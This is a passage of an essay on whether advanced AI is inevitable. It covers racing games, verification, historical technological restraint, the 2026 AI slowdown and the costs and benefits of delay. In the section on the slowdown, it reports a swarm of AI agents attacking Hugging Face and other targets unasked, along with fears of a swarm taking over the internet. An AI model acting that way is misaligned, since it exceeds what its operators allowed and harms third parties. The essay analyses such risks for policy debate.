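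Vinge also argued that people competing with each other would favour more dangerous forms of advanced AI, because rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable. How far this holds depends on the safety measure. Competitors have a reason to drop one that makes a product slower, but not one that makes it more reliable if customers refuse to buy unreliable products.

Vinge compared the Singularity to an avalanche, which a small disturbance can trigger. He thought people were still free to set the initial conditions so that things went better, although it might not be clear which way to push.

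### Two games

A simple game shows when competition makes restraint irrational and when it only makes restraint risky. Two developers each decide whether to race towards advanced AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 4. If both race, each gets 2, because they spend more and take more risks. A developer that holds back while the other races gets 0. The game has two versions, which differ only in what a developer gets by racing alone.

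| Your choice | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back (both games) | 4 | 0 |
| Race, first game | 5 | 2 |
| Race, second game | 3 | 2 |

In the first game, racing is better whatever the other developer does. If the other holds back, a developer gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. If the other races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Both developers therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because even a developer who is certain that the other will hold back does better by racing.

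The second game, which game theorists call a stag hunt or an assurance game, has two stable outcomes. If both developers expect restraint, neither gains by racing, since 4 is more than 3. If both expect a race, neither gains by holding back. Let *p* be the probability, in one developer's opinion, that the other will hold back. Then

- holding back pays 4*p* on average
- racing pays 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*

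Holding back is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is above two thirds. A developer that thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will hold back should still race, because it would do so badly if it held back alone.

Neither game makes a race inevitable in the first section's sense, because both developers could hold back in either one. In the first game, a forecaster can still be confident that they won't. Jacques Ellul, whom Dafoe discusses with 80,000 Hours, similarly described technology as something people choose under pressure.

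### Which game developers are playing

Whether competition leaves developers any choice depends mostly on what happens to the winner. Suppose a developer that races alone gets 5 if its AI stays under control and 0 if it does not, while each developer gets 4 if both hold back. Once the chance of losing control passes 20%, racing alone is worth less than 4 on average. At 40%, for example, it is worth 0.6 × 5, or 3. A developer then does better to hold back if the other does too, which turns the first game into the second.

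People in the industry disagree about this risk by far more than 20 percentage points, so two developers may believe they are in different games, and the more optimistic one can start a race that the other would have avoided. Suppose the first developer puts the risk at 10%, values racing alone at 4.5, and will race whatever the second does. The second puts the risk at 40% and would hold back if the first did. But it knows that the first will race, which leaves it a choice between holding back, worth 0, and racing, worth 2, so it races too.

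Some people reject the payoff for joint restraint as well. *The Stories We Govern By* analyses a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who considers growth the source of everything good and stagnation the enemy. If he is right, joint restraint might be worth 1 instead of 4, and two developers who race are getting what they both prefer. MIRI, by contrast, expects those who control superintelligence to gain immense power only briefly, before the systems themselves take over. For MIRI, racing alone is therefore worth far less than joint restraint.

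President Donald Trump's argument about competition with China assumes something like the first game. In September 2026, after Amodei and other technology leaders urged a slowdown, he rejected the idea. According to Business Today, he said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI, wins". *Why do we need social singularity?* says that his administration also sees the American AI industry as critical to continuing military dominance, and that China is putting vast resources into AI research, partly for military purposes.

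Trump's argument is strong against a slowdown by the United States alone, because a country that holds back alone gets 0 in both games. To count against a slowdown that China joins, the argument needs another premise, either that victory is worth more than mutual restraint or that China would probably cheat. His remark that the United States is ahead also weakens the case for maximum speed, because a leader that knows the size of its lead can give up part of it to be more careful without being overtaken.

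The argument also hardly applies to companies in the same country. OpenAI and Anthropic are both subject to American law, so Congress could impose the same limits on each and neither would be holding back alone. The United States and China have no government above them that could do this.

### What verification changes

Verification means checking whether the other side is keeping its promise. In the second game, it works by changing what a developer believes the other will do. A developer that thinks there is a 50% chance the other will hold back expects a payoff of 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing. If inspections raise that probability to 90%, it expects 3.6 from restraint and 2.9 from racing, so it holds back.

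In the first game, information alone doesn't help, and verification has to reduce the payoff from cheating. Suppose inspectors catch a secret racer with probability *d*, early enough for the other developer to start racing too, so that both get 2. The cheater's average payoff is then 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, or 5 − 3*d*, which is less than the 4 from mutual restraint if *d* is above one third. Inspectors could therefore make restraint stable even if they missed almost two thirds of cheats.

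Inspections also protect the developer who held back, because it gets 2 instead of 0 whenever inspectors catch the other cheating. If they catch half of all cheats, a developer should hold back when it thinks the probability that the other will hold back is above two thirds, just as in the second game. If they catch 80%, the threshold falls to about 22%.

All this assumes that the other developer can catch up after inspectors discover cheating. If a few months' lead in advanced AI proved decisive, inspectors would have to discover the cheating within weeks.

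William Dally, the NVIDIA executive who told senators that the genie was out of the bottle, gave a reason why verification might be hopeless. He said that AI algorithms are widely published and anyone can send AI software anywhere in the world at the press of a button. This would make it very hard for a government to withdraw existing models. It matters less for a limit on training new ones, because training takes large quantities of the chips that NVIDIA sells, which have to be shipped physically.

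### More than two developers

Collective restraint becomes harder as the number of developers grows. Suppose there are five, and each has a 90% chance of holding back. If they decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so there is about a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead. If the same event or law determines what all five do, the chance that they all hold back is 90%.

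Whether developers' decisions are independent or linked can determine what each developer should do. Suppose five developers play the second game, one racer leaves anyone who holds back with nothing, and each developer thinks every other is 90% likely to hold back. Each should hold back only if the probability that *all four* of the others will do so is above two thirds. If the others decide independently, that probability is 0.9⁴, or about 0.656, so all five should race. If the others all make the same choice, it is 0.9, so all five should hold back.

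With 20 independent developers, the chance that all of them would show restraint would be only 12%. Limits on AI are therefore easier to maintain while few organisations can afford to build frontier models. Developers could also make their choices depend on each other's. For example, a developer could promise to stop if all the others stop and inspectors confirm it, so that it doesn't risk holding back alone.

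A single defector would not necessarily build advanced AI soon. It would lack the research and competition of the other four, so the chance of advanced AI arriving in any given year could still fall considerably.

### Belief in inevitability as a cause

In the second game, talk can change the outcome. Suppose two developers each think there is a 75% chance that the other will hold back, so both do. Then they hear a series of speakers claim that nobody will ever slow down, and each lowers that estimate to 60%. Both now race, which makes the speakers look right. Merton, the sociologist who collected cases of multiple discovery, also studied such self-fulfilling prophecies. The standard example is a bank run, in which customers hear a false rumour that a sound bank is failing, withdraw their money and so make it fail. In the first game, the same speeches would change nothing, since both developers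 would have raced anyway.

Fisher and Severini think that belief in inevitability is self-fulfilling in AI. If AGI does become inevitable, they write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors have come to believe that it is. They reach this conclusion by comparing the assumptions of writers who expect a transformation with those of sceptics, and have no data on what companies or governments did. They point out that Vinge did not mention competition when he first argued in print, in 1983, that the Singularity was inevitable, and that he added it ten years later.

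Their mechanism depends on a second belief, that arriving first brings a lasting advantage. Somebody who thought advanced AI was certain to come, but that latecomers could copy it cheaply, would have good reason to let others pay for the research. So the pressure comes mainly from the belief in a lasting advantage. The belief in inevitability adds to it by making it seem pointless to ask everyone to stop.

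Fisher and Severini also suspect that the belief spreads partly through evidence that only looks independent of it. Bostrom rejected Vinge's arguments and relied instead on expert surveys to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Only 31% of those invited to the more recent survey replied, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had organised. Believers were probably more likely to answer, so what looked like a neutral forecast may have reflected the community's existing opinion.

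In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach looked for the same belief among legislators. She analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She grouped passages into themes and identified three ideas that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up: that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies must build it to protect American interests and values.

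Leach presents the second idea as one that industry passed on to senators, but her examples don't establish who influenced whom. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that nobody could put the genie back in the bottle, and Dally used the same image at the third. Senator Blumenthal's remark that a pause wasn't going to happen also came before Dally testified. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified at the first hearing, but Leach acknowledges that he never explicitly called AI inevitable. She infers the assumption from how he described his company's options, which were to release its systems gradually or to build a very powerful one in secret and release it all at once.

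Blumenthal cited competition as his reason for ruling out a pause. He compared AI to a gold rush in which everybody was heading for the gold and there were few law enforcers. That reasonably explains why companies wouldn't stop voluntarily, but it is a strange reason for a senator to give, since Congress can pass laws and fund people to enforce them.

Leach also finds a contradiction in the industry's testimony, in which witnesses described AI as unstoppable but warned that heavy regulation would hold it back. The two claims are consistent if the first is about the world and the second is about the United States, as in Vinge's argument. The third idea adds the missing step, that China is the "someone else" in that argument.

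*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) studies two essays from autumn 2024 by the heads of rival AI companies. *The Intelligence Age*, by OpenAI's Altman, is about 1,000 words long, and *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Anthropic's Amodei, is about 10,000. Barkett uses critical discourse analysis, which examines how a text's wording and omissions make a social arrangement look natural. Barkett argues that both men distance themselves from hype before making enormous predictions, and that both present AGI as the next step in human history. In Barkett's reading, they admit risks without letting them alter the forecast, and they make their companies seem indispensable without discussing commercial interests.

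Altman's essay fits this description better than Amodei's. Altman divides history into ages and writes that the path to the next one "is paved with compute, energy, and human will". Barkett comments that a path implies a destination that was already there. The passage that Barkett considers Amodei's most direct statement of this kind is about the rule of law and democracy. Amodei writes that humanity was already heading towards them, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", and that AI could help it get there faster. He does not say in that passage that AI itself is bound to arrive.

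Rival companies have reasons to sound different, so Barkett infers that the similarities between the two essays come at least partly from the position both companies occupy. Two essays are very little evidence for this, especially without a comparison essay by somebody outside the industry. Barkett accepts that imitation and shared market pressures may have contributed. Barkett also accepts as partly right the simpler explanation that talk of inevitability supports a company's valuation and humanitarian promises reduce the risk of regulation. Amodei still called for a slowdown two years later, despite any pressure from his company's position.

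Governments use similar language. *The Stories We Govern By* describes a study by Bareis and Katzenbach, who found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. They argue that such promises lock governments in, because investments then require returns and officials have to deliver what they promised. Researchers could trace this effect by tracking the investments, which makes it a more concrete explanation of how words shape outcomes than a general mood of inevitability.

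### Whether the rivalry would exist anyway

These studies establish what people said or wrote, but none measures what effect the words had. Fear of China, for example, might lead a government both to fund AI research and to describe AI as inevitable, in which case the description may have had no effect on the funding. To test for an effect, researchers could show some legislators testimony that calls AI unstoppable, show others the same testimony without that claim, and ask both groups whether they would support a pause. They could also check whether a company's spending changed after its directors became convinced that AGI was coming, while its competitors and the price of chips stayed the same. Barkett acknowledges that the analysis of the two essays cannot show whether readers were persuaded.

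A determinist can reply that the rivalry would continue even if everyone stopped talking about inevitability. Companies would still want customers, and governments would still fear each other's armies. Farming seems to have spread without anyone proclaiming it inevitable. Dafoe makes a related point in response to the claim that such talk stops citizens from imagining a different future. He thinks that giving activists a naive idea of what is possible doesn't help them, because they may waste their effort on changes that competition will undo.

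This reply is convincing about rivalry in general, but less so about AI in particular. The United States and China would compete in any case, but they could compete over many things, and somebody had to decide that AI mattered most. Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins is a forecast about a technology that doesn't exist yet. If officials in both countries came to think that the winner would probably lose control of the technology, they would have less reason to race, even if they disliked each other just as much.

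A prediction can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. For example, a bank that hears early of a rumour that it will fail can borrow enough cash to stay open. *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that the expectation of advanced AI could provoke organised opposition. Two of the witnesses at the Senate hearings, Russell and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had already reacted in this way by signing the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

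## Technologies that were stopped, delayed or redirected

The 2023 letter asked AI companies to hold back a useful technology. Scientists, firms and governments in other fields had already done this, for periods ranging from a few months to decades. Restraint here means deciding not to develop or use a technology that is feasible and offers an advantage. Past cases of restraint contradict the broadest version of the argument from competition, in which somebody always defects. Their implications for AI depend on why the restraint worked.

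### How researchers collected the cases

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) lists about ten kinds of valuable technology that people seem to have slowed drastically because of worries about safety or ethics. She says, for example, that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. She calls the entries guesses, and wonders in passing whether nuclear and biological weapons belong on the list or "just aren't useful".

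Grace works at AI Impacts, a research group that later studied a few cases in more depth. For its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, researchers looked for people or organisations that could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but gave it up because of harms that wouldn't directly affect them. They found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching earlier writing, then picked promising ones. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases the group had investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) and challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It also lists about a dozen that the group had not investigated, from airships to land mines.

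Matthijs Maas, who researches AI governance, has a preliminary longlist of about 160 cases in which technologies were delayed, restrained or abandoned, though he has yet to analyse many of them. His essay about them, *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), includes Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas also says that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered.

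Like the lists of multiple discoveries, these lists contain cases that researchers went looking for, so we can't use them to work out how common restraint is. To do that, we would need the total number of tempting technologies, which nobody knows. If there have been 200, 160 cases would make restraint the normal response, but if there have been 20,000, the rate is below 1%.

Some of Maas's entries may not be cases of restraint. He includes the flying shuttle, which weavers did without for five thousand years because nobody thought of it. He also includes electric cars. He says American drivers abandoned them in the early 1900s because petrol cars seemed more masculine and better for touring, but poor batteries are a simpler explanation.

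But Maas points out errors in the other direction too. Historians probably undercount restraint, because people remember the failures of arms control better than they remember cancelled weapons. And once a state has given up a technology, people tend to assume it would never have worked anyway.

In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts raises a different doubt about whether its own three cases show strong resistance to temptation. Its biggest reason for doubt is uncertainty about who could capture the value. For example, it estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost only $1–10 billion, but most of the benefit would go to people who hadn't paid for it. AI companies, by contrast, can charge their customers.

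One good case of restraint is enough to refute the claim that restraint is impossible. Estimating the chances of restraint with AI is harder, and requires looking at what helped or hindered it in cases with different outcomes.

### Cloned and gene-edited humans

In 1996 scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many countries then banned human reproductive cloning, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration calling on all its members to prohibit it. The United States still has no federal ban. Scientists in China announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, but thirty years after Dolly there is still no credible evidence of a cloned child.

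So far, people have stopped human cloning without inspectors or a binding global treaty. Grace finds it notable that so many countries barely pursue human cloning or genetic modification, although she thinks both would make them more competitive. But cloning offered little temptation and carried a strong stigma. Barnett and colleagues say any advantage from it would take decades to arrive. Infertile couples can already use IVF or donated eggs and sperm, and a clinic that offered cloning would risk the miscarriages and deformities common in cloned animals.

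Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that later generations can inherit. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genomes of twin girls. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The norm against such editing did not prevent this first violation, but no wave of imitators followed.

Researchers could also continue gene editing in a more acceptable form. They could edit a sick patient's cells without the patient's children inheriting the change, and in 2023 British regulators approved such a treatment for two inherited blood disorders.

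AI Impacts notes that most past technologies posed risks that grew as more was built, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, a ban on AI that worked as well as the norm against gene-edited babies would still be inadequate, because a society can recover from one illegal experiment on embryos but might not recover from one violation of the AI ban.

### Biological weapons after 1972

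President Richard Nixon ended the American programme of offensive biological weapons in 1969. In 1972, governments began signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling them. The Soviet Union signed the convention, then secretly expanded its own programme, much of it within a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned far more about the Soviet biological weapons programme from a scientist who defected in 1989, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. The United States had ended its own programme around the time of the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet Union, which also joined the treaty, had continued in secret.

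Nixon gave up relatively little by renouncing biological weapons. They act slowly and can infect the attacker's own troops, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Soviet leaders evidently judged the value of biological weapons differently, and they could cheat because the Biological Weapons Convention provided for no routine inspections. Inspections would have been difficult anyway, since vaccine laboratories can use much of the same equipment.

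The taboo on biological weapons may still have had some effect. According to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, no country openly has a programme today. A state that must hide its work can't recruit freely or publish results, which probably slows it down. But the Soviet programme lasted about two decades after the treaty.

### Recombinant DNA after Asilomar

In 1974 a group of prominent biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because they feared that somebody might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for experiments that seemed riskier. Some experiments remained off limits.

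The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. It relaxed them over the next few years as the feared accidents did not happen. The company Genentech had bacteria making human insulin by 1978, and American regulators approved the drug in 1982.

Asilomar delayed some experiments by months and changed how laboratories did them, but it didn't prevent the technology and wasn't meant to. The scientists could coordinate because few laboratories had the skills, many depended on the same funder, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. They also knew what would end the moratorium, which made it easier to join. Anyone who held back in 1974 was giving up a few months of work, and their rivals were probably doing the same.

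### Nuclear power

According to AI Impacts, the United States built no new nuclear power plants between 1978 and 2023. Regulators kept adding requirements until new plants no longer made financial sense, while the rest of the economy kept growing. Somebody told in 1978 that construction would stop for so long might have expected the cause to be a war or an economic collapse.

The story needs some correction, according to its own footnote. The 45 years run from the start of construction at one plant to the completion of another, and in 2016 builders finished a reactor at Watts Bar that they had begun in 1973. The decline was still large. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear power to supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000, but its share has been about 20% since the late 1980s.

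AI Impacts estimates that safety oversight multiplied the construction costs of American nuclear plants by ten. At first, the cost per kilowatt fell by a constant fraction with each doubling of total capacity, as usually happens with a new technology. From about 1970, regulation and local opposition led companies to build fewer plants, so they had fewer chances to learn from building them. The plants stayed expensive, which gave utilities another reason not to order them. Slower growth in electricity demand during the 1970s also contributed to the decline, as did high interest rates, which hurt projects that took years to finish.

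Opponents of nuclear power had several advantages. Nobody can build a reactor in secret, and investors wait many years for a return. Coal and gas could supply the electricity instead. Campaigners could also cite memorable accidents such as Chernobyl for decades.

Countries differed greatly in how much they restrained nuclear power. Italy voted against it in a 1987 referendum and Germany decided in 2011 to close its plants, while France got most of its electricity from reactors. AI Impacts argues that American regulation slowed research everywhere, and that countries still build designs that engineers had developed before 1970. China's experimental molten salt reactor, for example, produces 2 megawatts of heat, while an American one with a similar design produced 7 megawatts in the 1960s. A worldwide slowdown would count against the determinist view that the technology simply moved to other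 countries.

If that is right, Vinge's warning that a ban merely lets someone else get there first is too simple. Other countries could copy existing reactors, but they didn't automatically replace the research that Americans had stopped doing. AI Impacts thinks this holds more generally, because innovation depends on clusters of skilled people, investors and institutions that are hard to rebuild elsewhere. It concludes that governments can prevent innovation much more easily than they can stop existing technology from spreading.

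### Whether the same conditions hold for AI

Five conditions helped in at least some of these cases. AI meets them unevenly:

| Condition | Where it helped | How far AI meets it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few capable actors | Recombinant DNA | Well for training frontier models, badly for copying finished ones |
| Visible activity | Nuclear power | Partly, since data centres are easy to see but their calculations are not |
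| Weak or slow payoff | Human cloning | Badly |
| Substitutes | Nuclear power, gene editing | Partly, since less capable AI can do some of the same work |
| Stigma | Biological weapons, cloning | Weakly, though opposition is growing |

The best argument that governments could restrain AI is based on the supply of chips. AI Impacts points out that at several stages of the supply chain, only one or a few companies in the world can do the most advanced work. A government that could track the chips wouldn't have to watch every programmer. The biologists at Asilomar had no comparable bottleneck, because the materials for their experiments were relatively cheap.

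Tracking chips is less useful against copies of existing models, since running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Better algorithms could also reduce the computing power needed for training, until a powerful model no longer required a large data centre. AI Impacts expects algorithmic progress to slow dramatically under a long pause, as money and talent move to other industries. That is plausible for open research, but a government with a secret project would have strong reasons to keep funding it.

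Inspectors would also have to work out what a data centre was being used for. A nuclear plant under construction soon becomes obvious, but as AI Impacts says, a data centre that is training an AI may be difficult to distinguish from one that is updating a search engine. In this respect, a data centre is more like a vaccine laboratory that can also make weapons. Inspectors might need access to a company's staff and records as well as its buildings.

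Commercial value is the biggest obstacle to restraining AI. Maas observes that unilateral restraint was easier when a project had a long, uncertain route to success and nothing profitable to sell along the way. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that politicians will find it harder to win support for strict rules on AI than on nuclear power, because a company can train and deploy an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later. Revenue from each model also helps to pay for the next one.

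The payoff from *advanced* AI is still uncertain. AI Impacts replies that policymakers know only that somebody is promising them enormous gains, much as promoters did with other technologies. That reply was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because companies now earn a great deal from less advanced AI. They would keep much of the incentive to improve it even if they doubted the larger promises.

Restricting sales might slow AI development less than it slowed nuclear power. Utilities had to build reactors to learn how to build them cheaply, but an AI company can use an unreleased model internally to help develop the next one. A rule that covered only public releases would cut the company's revenue but still allow that research.

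A taboo on a technology is easiest to establish before many careers and investments depend on it. Climate scientists kept geoengineering research rare for decades, until the editor of a major journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold. AI is far past that stage, but the American public seems to be turning against it. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports the view that voters in November's midterm elections showed they were "unhappy about AI".

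Matthew Barnett, later a co-founder of Mechanize, argued in 2023 that an indefinite ban on AI would probably require a worldwide police state. But according to AI Impacts, he accepted that regulation within existing institutions might hold AI research back for about 50 years. Most of the historical pauses AI Impacts found had lasted about that long, so there is little historical evidence about longer ones.

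### The slowdown of 2026

Amodei has changed his view on the speed of AI development more than his view on whether anyone can stop it. In April 2025, he wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that progress in the technology was "inexorable" and added, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it". In January 2026, he still called humanity's passage into the AI era "both turbulent and inevitable", in an essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026). In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the pace at which they improve AI.

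Amodei gave two reasons. First, he believed that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Evaluators at METR later found faster progress at his own company too. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. AI Impacts calls incidents like the Hugging Face attack warning shots, and Chernobyl shows how much they can change opinion.

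His plan, which he linked to the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, had three steps:

1. Companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The heads of rival companies quickly supported the Anthropic CEO's call for a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* names Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Their support had limits. According to Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet 'swarm' threat*, Altman had told OpenAI's employees that the company was open to slowing down but that he worried competitors would not want to coordinate. Outlook India's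 *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Companies could then still use those capabilities in their own research.

Both leading companies delayed or shelved some of their work. OpenAI paused some of its training during 2026 and, Reuters reported in September, shelved the public release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* adds that six METR researchers have had employee-like access to new Claude models since mid-October.

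Yet both companies continued to release frontier models, the Bulgarian news site Actualno reports in *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), and Anthropic brought out Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Google apparently kept releasing models too. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost on Freedom Bunker and so a weak source, counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

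Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, says Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced the delay. This is weak evidence that restraint isn't always disastrous for a company, since it covers only one morning's trading and Anthropic had joined the stock market only that month.

In late November Amodei asked Congress to go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists his proposals, which include independent tests, government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful new model to build its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. Officials with the power to block models might become very cautious because, as AI Impacts notes, people blame regulators for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful.

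In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are mostly about why a pause would be undesirable. He says that AI will bring great benefits, that developers can build it safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. The last reason, like Trump's argument about China, counts only against a pause that those states refuse to join. Amodei believes coordination could slow AI but has little faith that it could stop it, and he doesn't explain why in the essay's opening argument.

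Critics who want a halt find this frustrating. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, TheZvi complains that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can lead a race to better safety practices, and that its best practices are still woefully inadequate. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban superintelligence outright.

The governments whose agreement matters most have shown little enthusiasm for the September proposal. Trump rejected it. Alberto reports that Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook", and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, saw it as an attempt to exclude China from governing AI. Their suspicion isn't surprising. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, so he is asking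 China to cooperate in a slowdown designed to preserve its rivals' lead.

As of early December 2026, the United States still has no federal law that would impose such a slowdown. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January and their leaders want legislation, but Trump can veto it. The year's events most resemble the 1974 moratorium, in which researchers briefly held back some of their own work, intending to resume it. They show that AI developers can choose to wait for weeks or months, but they aren't evidence that anyone could make all developers wait for years.

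### What a delay is worth

Smith argues on Noahpinion that slowing AI progress would achieve little against an intelligence explosion. He says halving the rate of progress might delay the explosion from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. He calls this "small potatoes" for anyone who expects a catastrophe.

His arithmetic is right if progress is steady. When developers keep a fraction *f* of their former pace, the remaining time becomes 1/*f* times as long. From the start of 2027, an explosion due at the start of 2032 is five years away, and halving the pace makes it ten:

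| Share of former pace | Years from the start of 2027 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 2032 |
| 75% | 6.7 | 2033 |
| 50% | 10 | 2037 |
| 25% | 20 | 2047 |
| 10% | 50 | 2077 |

The benefit depends on when the slowdown begins and how long it lasts. If people waited until 2030 to halve the pace, the two remaining years would become four, and the explosion would come in 2034. If they halved it in 2027 but returned to the original pace after two years, they would delay the explosion by only one year.

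The table also suggests that Smith draws too sharp a contrast between a feasible slowdown and an impossible halt, because a severe slowdown could last longer than most careers. Grace identifies the underlying habit, in which people who decide that a pause can't last forever treat it as if it would last no time at all.

He also assumes that slowing down works only while progress is steady, but a fixed waiting period has its largest proportional effect when progress is explosive. Suppose the next generation of AI takes six months to build, and each later one takes half as long as the one before because the AI does more of the work. Ten generations would take only about 12 months. If developers had to wait 90 days before using each new model to build the next, the nine waits would add about 27 months, for a total of about 39. Anthropic's 14-day wait would add only about four months.

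With a 90-day wait, developers could never build more than about four generations a year, however good the AI became at research. This is a simplified upper limit on the effect, because staff and older models could keep working on the next generation during the wait, each generation might bring a bigger improvement than the last, and a developer that ignored the rule would soon be far ahead. But the example shows that Smith's two options, a constant slowdown and a complete halt, are not the only ones.

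The value of a few extra years then depends on how people use them. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says current models are far more informative, so even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

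Suppose the chance of a catastrophe would be 20% if the explosion came in 2032, and each extra year of safety research cut it by a tenth. A five-year delay would reduce it to 0.2 × 0.9⁵, or about 12%. If the research achieved nothing, the chance would still be 20%. Smith expects it to stay close to 20%, because the AI's abilities would quickly outgrow anything people had learned beforehand. Amodei would have to show that lessons from today's models still apply to their much more capable successors, and nobody has been able to test that.

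A delay can also change who makes the decisions, which matters even if researchers learn nothing in the meantime. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so he could still veto limits on AI during an intelligence explosion in mid-2028, but not during one in 2030.

Even a delay of a few years would matter to the people who live through it. If the alternative were extinction, five more years for eight billion people would add up to 40 billion years of life. The same reasoning counts against delay if advanced AI would cure diseases. About 60 million people die each year, and Amodei's father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

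## The record of AI progress and what sustains it

A slowdown only matters if AI would otherwise keep improving. Almost everyone agrees that AI has improved a great deal, but it is harder to say by how much, and harder still to say what would make it stop. The two best-known general measures are the ECI and the time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

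### One scale from many tests

According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score close to the maximum and the test can no longer distinguish between them. A single benchmark is therefore a poor long-term record of progress, so Epoch AI builds the ECI from 41 benchmarks of varying difficulty.

The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*:

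expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model should score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, while WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML, and one with an ECI of 150 should score 72% and 59%. At 166, the formula gives about 99% and 84%, so a much better model could still score noticeably higher on WeirdML but hardly any higher on ARC-AGI.

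Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the test scores. Because each model takes several tests and each test covers many models, Epoch can compare GPT-4 with a model from 2026 through the models in between. Epoch sets the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between capability scores are meaningful.

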